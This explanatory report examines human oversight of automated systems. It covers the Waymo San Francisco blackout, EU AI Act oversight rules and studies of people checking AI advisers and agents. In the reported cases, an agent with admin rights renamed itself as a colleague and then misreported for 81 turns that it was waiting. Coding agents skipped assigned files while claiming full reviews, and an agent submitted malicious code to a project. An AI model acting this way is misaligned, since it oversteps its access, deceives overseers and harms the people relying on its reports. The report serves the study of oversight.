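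On 20 December 2025, the day of the King Air landing, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark from about noon. Waymo (2026) says in a filing with California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and for some hours they had no notable trouble.

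The cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual level and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Over 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. The filing does not give the number of cars that were waiting for a confirmation, and Waymo points out that some had stopped in traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

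City officials described more serious consequences at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA reports 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The staff of Waymo's hotline for emergency workers were also overloaded, so firefighters and police had trouble reaching the people who could have helped them move the cars. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified that her department had called the hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

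Remote help works well when cars need it at different times. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each need an agent 1 per cent of the time. On average 8 agents will be busy, and if the cars' problems are unrelated, 20 agents will be too few only about 0.01 per cent of the time. If a power cut raises each car's need to 5 per cent, requests will arrive twice as fast as 20 agents can answer them, and a queue will build up even if every agent works perfectly. This is a common-mode failure, and staffing for an ordinary busy day would not prevent it.

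The cars could usually manage without the confirmations. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. These human checks were meant to prevent rare collisions, but they had become a cause of blocked roads. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

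Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them. This should shorten the queue in another power cut. But the cars will also cross more dark intersections without human help, so Waymo has accepted a little more risk of a wrong crossing in exchange for fewer blocked intersections.

### When stopping is not enough

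The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car belongs at Level 3 of the usual scale of driving automation if it pauses there to wait for help when a human driver would not. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request, whereas a Level 4 system has to make itself safe. By Smith's test, a car that waits in the road for an answer still has a human fallback, even though that person is in Michigan or the Philippines.

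One stopped taxi may be only a nuisance, but dozens stopped during an emergency can block the fire engines a city needs. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on where the car is and how many others have stopped. An aircraft has fewer options, because even Autoland has to fly to a runway before it can stop.

Auto GCAS, automatic TCAS response and Autoland have an easier task in another respect, because they mostly step in when a person has failed and the aircraft still works. Engineers can also define the danger in advance with a few measurements, such as height above the ground or time without a response from the pilot. None of them could have saved United 232, because they all depend on working flight controls and nobody had programmed a machine to steer with the engines.

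Driverless cars face a much wider range of situations, and their record suggests that they handle ordinary city traffic very well. Waymo's engineers had programmed the software to handle a power cut at a traffic signal, but they had not prepared for hundreds of cars sending queries about dark signals to remote staff at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and bring down the phone network as well as the traffic lights, leaving the cars with fewer safe places to stop and no way to contact remote staff.

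## Does human oversight catch the failures of AI advisers and agents?

Autopilots and plant controllers do narrow jobs, and engineers can list many of the ways they fail. Newer AI systems do less predictable work. An AI adviser recommends something, such as a diagnosis, and a person decides whether to follow it. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, running code and sending messages. Most agents and many recent advisers use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Lawmakers and companies often rely on a person to catch the wrong answers.

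### What EU law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

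Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Nobody can yet measure how well Article 14 works in practice.

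*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green found that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them, such as recognising which recommendations were wrong. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before using an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

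Much of the research on automation bias supports Green's first point. The two-person rule for biometric matches is also weaker than it sounds. If both people look at the same match on the same screen, their errors are likely to be highly correlated.

There is still a case for keeping the requirement. Overseers who miss many errors also catch some, and they may have information the system lacks, such as that an applicant's gap in employment was due to illness. People affected by a decision can also appeal to an overseer who has the authority to reverse it. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so regulators could demand test results showing that overseers catch errors, which is close to what Green proposed. His criticism will apply in full if regulators accept a named person and a stop button as enough.

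### Advisers: usually better than people alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the standard meta-analysis of human-AI teams in 2024. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, if a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, together they might be right 80 per cent of the time.

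People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if the person's main job is to decide when to overrule the AI, because someone who is worse at the task will often overrule it wrongly. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work.

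Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, so their results are outdated as a measure of AI performance. But the pattern may matter more as AI improves, because AI will outperform the person checking it on more tasks.

Medical experiments since then have had mixed results. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors worked through decisions about patients' care. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on its advice.

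A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested more directly whether doctors catch bad advice. In the trial, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, but the training did not fully protect them from the planted errors.

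Patients may have trouble getting the right advice from AI. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people using their usual methods. People often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. An AI adviser's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it works with a person.

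The best results come from a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women. The AI marked suspicious areas on the X-ray images and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists with the AI found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual two readers, with 44 per cent fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with the AI. The trial shows that a careful division of work between trained specialists and AI can succeed on a large scale, but not how often radiologists corrected the AI.

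### Approval fatigue and the volume of an agent's work

Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who see one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. If checking a request properly takes 30 seconds, the user spends 50 minutes a day checking and finds something harmful about once every ten days. A user who approves everything unread saves those 50 minutes and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. As with an alarm that is usually silent, inattention does no harm on most days. If the agent could do the 90 safest things each day without asking, the user would need only five minutes to check the other ten requests, and 1 in 100 would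 be harmful. That is a much more reasonable job, as long as someone has correctly identified which 90 are safe.

A person who approves each step can also miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer would have had to search 201 events logged over 22 minutes to find the only two that changed anything outside the agent, which were the renaming and the misdirected message.

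Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents almost never acted on it. Human review could have caught the error in 33 per cent of the runs, compared with 74 per cent for an independent judge that read the overlooked evidence. These two figures are weak because they are an AI model's judgements about what might have worked, and no people were involved in the original runs.

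Reading the agent's summary is quicker than reading the log, but the summary may be wrong. In a 2026 study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the omission.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent that uses a web browser. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

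In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. When they had the agent add a pizza to an online basket, one of nine completed attempts was wrong. But when they asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer. Participants complained that the record of the agent's work was long and repetitive.

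The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

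For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and averages:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
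| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People detected wrong answers faster with the new display, but they did not detect more of them. They were also more confident about the ones they missed, possibly because rows of green ticks are reassuring even when a tick is wrong. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but they missed nearly half of the wrong answers even though they were experienced users who knew they were looking for errors.

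Even so, this checking was worthwhile because half of the answers were wrong. With the ordinary display, participants caught 13 wrong answers and rejected only 2 correct ones. If the agent were wrong only 1 time in 100, people with the same detection rates who checked 1,000 answers would catch about 5 of the 10 wrong ones and reject about 80 of the 990 correct ones. That might still be worthwhile if rejecting a correct answer only means running the task again, but not if the person replaces it with a worse one.

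### Confident reviewers of faulty code

A larger experiment looked at code, which is easier to mark as right or wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and had an obvious defect on two others, which made an automatic test fail. On the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the test. The researchers told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

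Participants readily noticed the obvious defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to fix a defect. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably reading and thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks could therefore easily reward people who miss defects.

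Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that a person needs to understand a process to supervise it.

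An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups were small and their tasks partly differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop fits Bainbridge's advice that machines should fail obviously. The silent defects were hard to catch because the code appeared to work from everything the participants could easily see.

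### How much review do companies use, and how much do they need?

Companies that use agents have mostly kept them under close human supervision. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in use or on trial (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74 per cent relied on people to check the results. The survey drew partly on the researchers' own contacts, and the figures may already be out of date because agents have improved a lot since.

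The interviews suggest that these teams combine human vigilance with other safeguards. Some agents can read a live system but not change it. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage, until their work has passed automatic checks. In some systems, a second AI model scores each answer, and people review the low-scoring ones plus a random sample of the rest. The survey shows how common human checking is, but Pan and colleagues did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

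The amount of review an agent needs depends on whether anyone can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patients' records. Each system answered a question, such as whether a patient had developed kidney damage after a scan, and gave its confidence in the answer. The researchers then looked for the rule that required the least clinician review while reaching a target for overall reliability.

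Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach 76 per cent accuracy, the first needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its audits and the second 29.6 per cent. Ranking the systems by accuracy alone would not have shown this difference in the amount of human review needed.

These shares are high for such a small improvement. If reviewers corrected every error they saw, checking about 12 per cent of the first system's audits, chosen at random, would raise its average accuracy to 76 per cent. The actual share is larger partly because Chatrath and colleagues required statistical evidence from new cases that the system would meet the target, which calls for a safety margin.

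Reviewers' own errors limit how much even a full review can improve accuracy. Suppose clinicians caught only 39 per cent of wrong audits, the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed, and never made a correct one wrong. Reviewing every audit would then raise the first system's accuracy only from 72.8 to about 83 per cent. A hospital that wanted 95 per cent would need a better system or better reviewers.

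### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make the more pessimistic claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and they argue that using agents weakens all three. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI models partly on users' approval, so if tired users approve confident answers that are easy to skim, the models may learn to produce more of them, making later errors harder to notice.

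Only some of this rests on data about agents. Interviews with experienced developers found that they assumed an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for approval fatigue comes largely from users' own accounts and software companies. For the effects of long-term use, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of chatbots and older automation. One of the chatbot studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and the automation research includes Bainbridge's paper. They cite no study that followed people overseeing agents for months and showed that those people caught fewer errors than before. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis. The evidence that people oversee agents poorly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents makes them worse at it.

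Their remedies are aimed at developers and employers. Developers should make the agent interrupt less often but require more thought when it does. For example, users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgement. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the task without AI, and avoid appointing an overseer who benefits from approving the work. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

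Planted errors are the most promising of these remedies because they measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, which the other remedies are supposed to improve. They could also make reviewers more alert, as more frequent signals do in vigilance experiments. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against staff. Reviewers might also learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones. Friction has a drawback too, as people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce over-reliance.

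The most serious objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and that more and more users report losing concentration.

The coding experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Frequent users of agents did about as well as the others, though they should have done worse if using agents seriously damaged people's judgement. Neither result is conclusive, because the experiment was short and frequent users may differ from the others in other ways. The improvement between rounds does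 suggest that quick feedback on missed errors can help, but most overseers rarely get any.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer two other objections, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem and that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. Relying on better tools and explanations is risky, since the new display for the web agent raised people's confidence without helping them catch more wrong answers. Better-behaved AI might make oversight unnecessary one day, but that is no reason to neglect oversight of the agents people use now.

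### Two events in the summer of 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 show that people can be both a safeguard against failures and a source of them. In one, AI models reached real organisations because people had misconfigured the tests the models were in. A more attentive person approving each step might have helped, but the human error came before the models did anything, and a correct configuration would have prevented the problem. Bainbridge's point that designers also make errors applies to the people who set up tests.

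In the other case, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. This is a clear rescue, made under favorable conditions. The code could not affect the project until a person accepted it. A maintainer usually knows the project well, can take time to read a change, and has no stake in whether the agent finishes its task. How often maintainers catch such code is unknown, because malicious changes that are accepted may stay hidden.

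### How overseeing an agent differs from flying an aircraft

Most agents can wait while a person works out what is wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66 per cent of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to read the output before it takes effect. This advantage disappears if the agent acts without waiting, because it can do more in a minute than a person can follow.

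Oversight is harder when there is more to watch. A single user may have several agents running at once, while an airliner has two pilots for one aircraft. Eight of the 12 participants in the first web-agent study wanted to leave the agent working while they did something else. They would return to a long record of events they had not watched, much like Bainbridge's operator, who has to take over suddenly without a feel for the process.

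Many of an agent's mistakes can also be undone, unlike a crash. A programmer can restore the previous version of a file, but nobody can unsend a message, and a payment may be hard to recover. Retrying can make things worse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which agents that lost the confirmation of an action and simply retried it duplicated its effects in 53 per cent of trials. It therefore makes sense to save people's attention for steps that are hard to reverse and let the agent do the rest in a sandbox.

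Aviation is furthest ahead in training. Airline pilots need a licence, recent practice and regular tests in a simulator. Most people who oversee agents have no equivalent, and many are ordinary users who turned to the agent because they lacked the time or skill to do the task themselves. An autopilot behaves much the same for years, but companies replace AI models often, so people who have learned where one model tends to go wrong may soon have to learn it again for the next. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running because new ones broke their systems.
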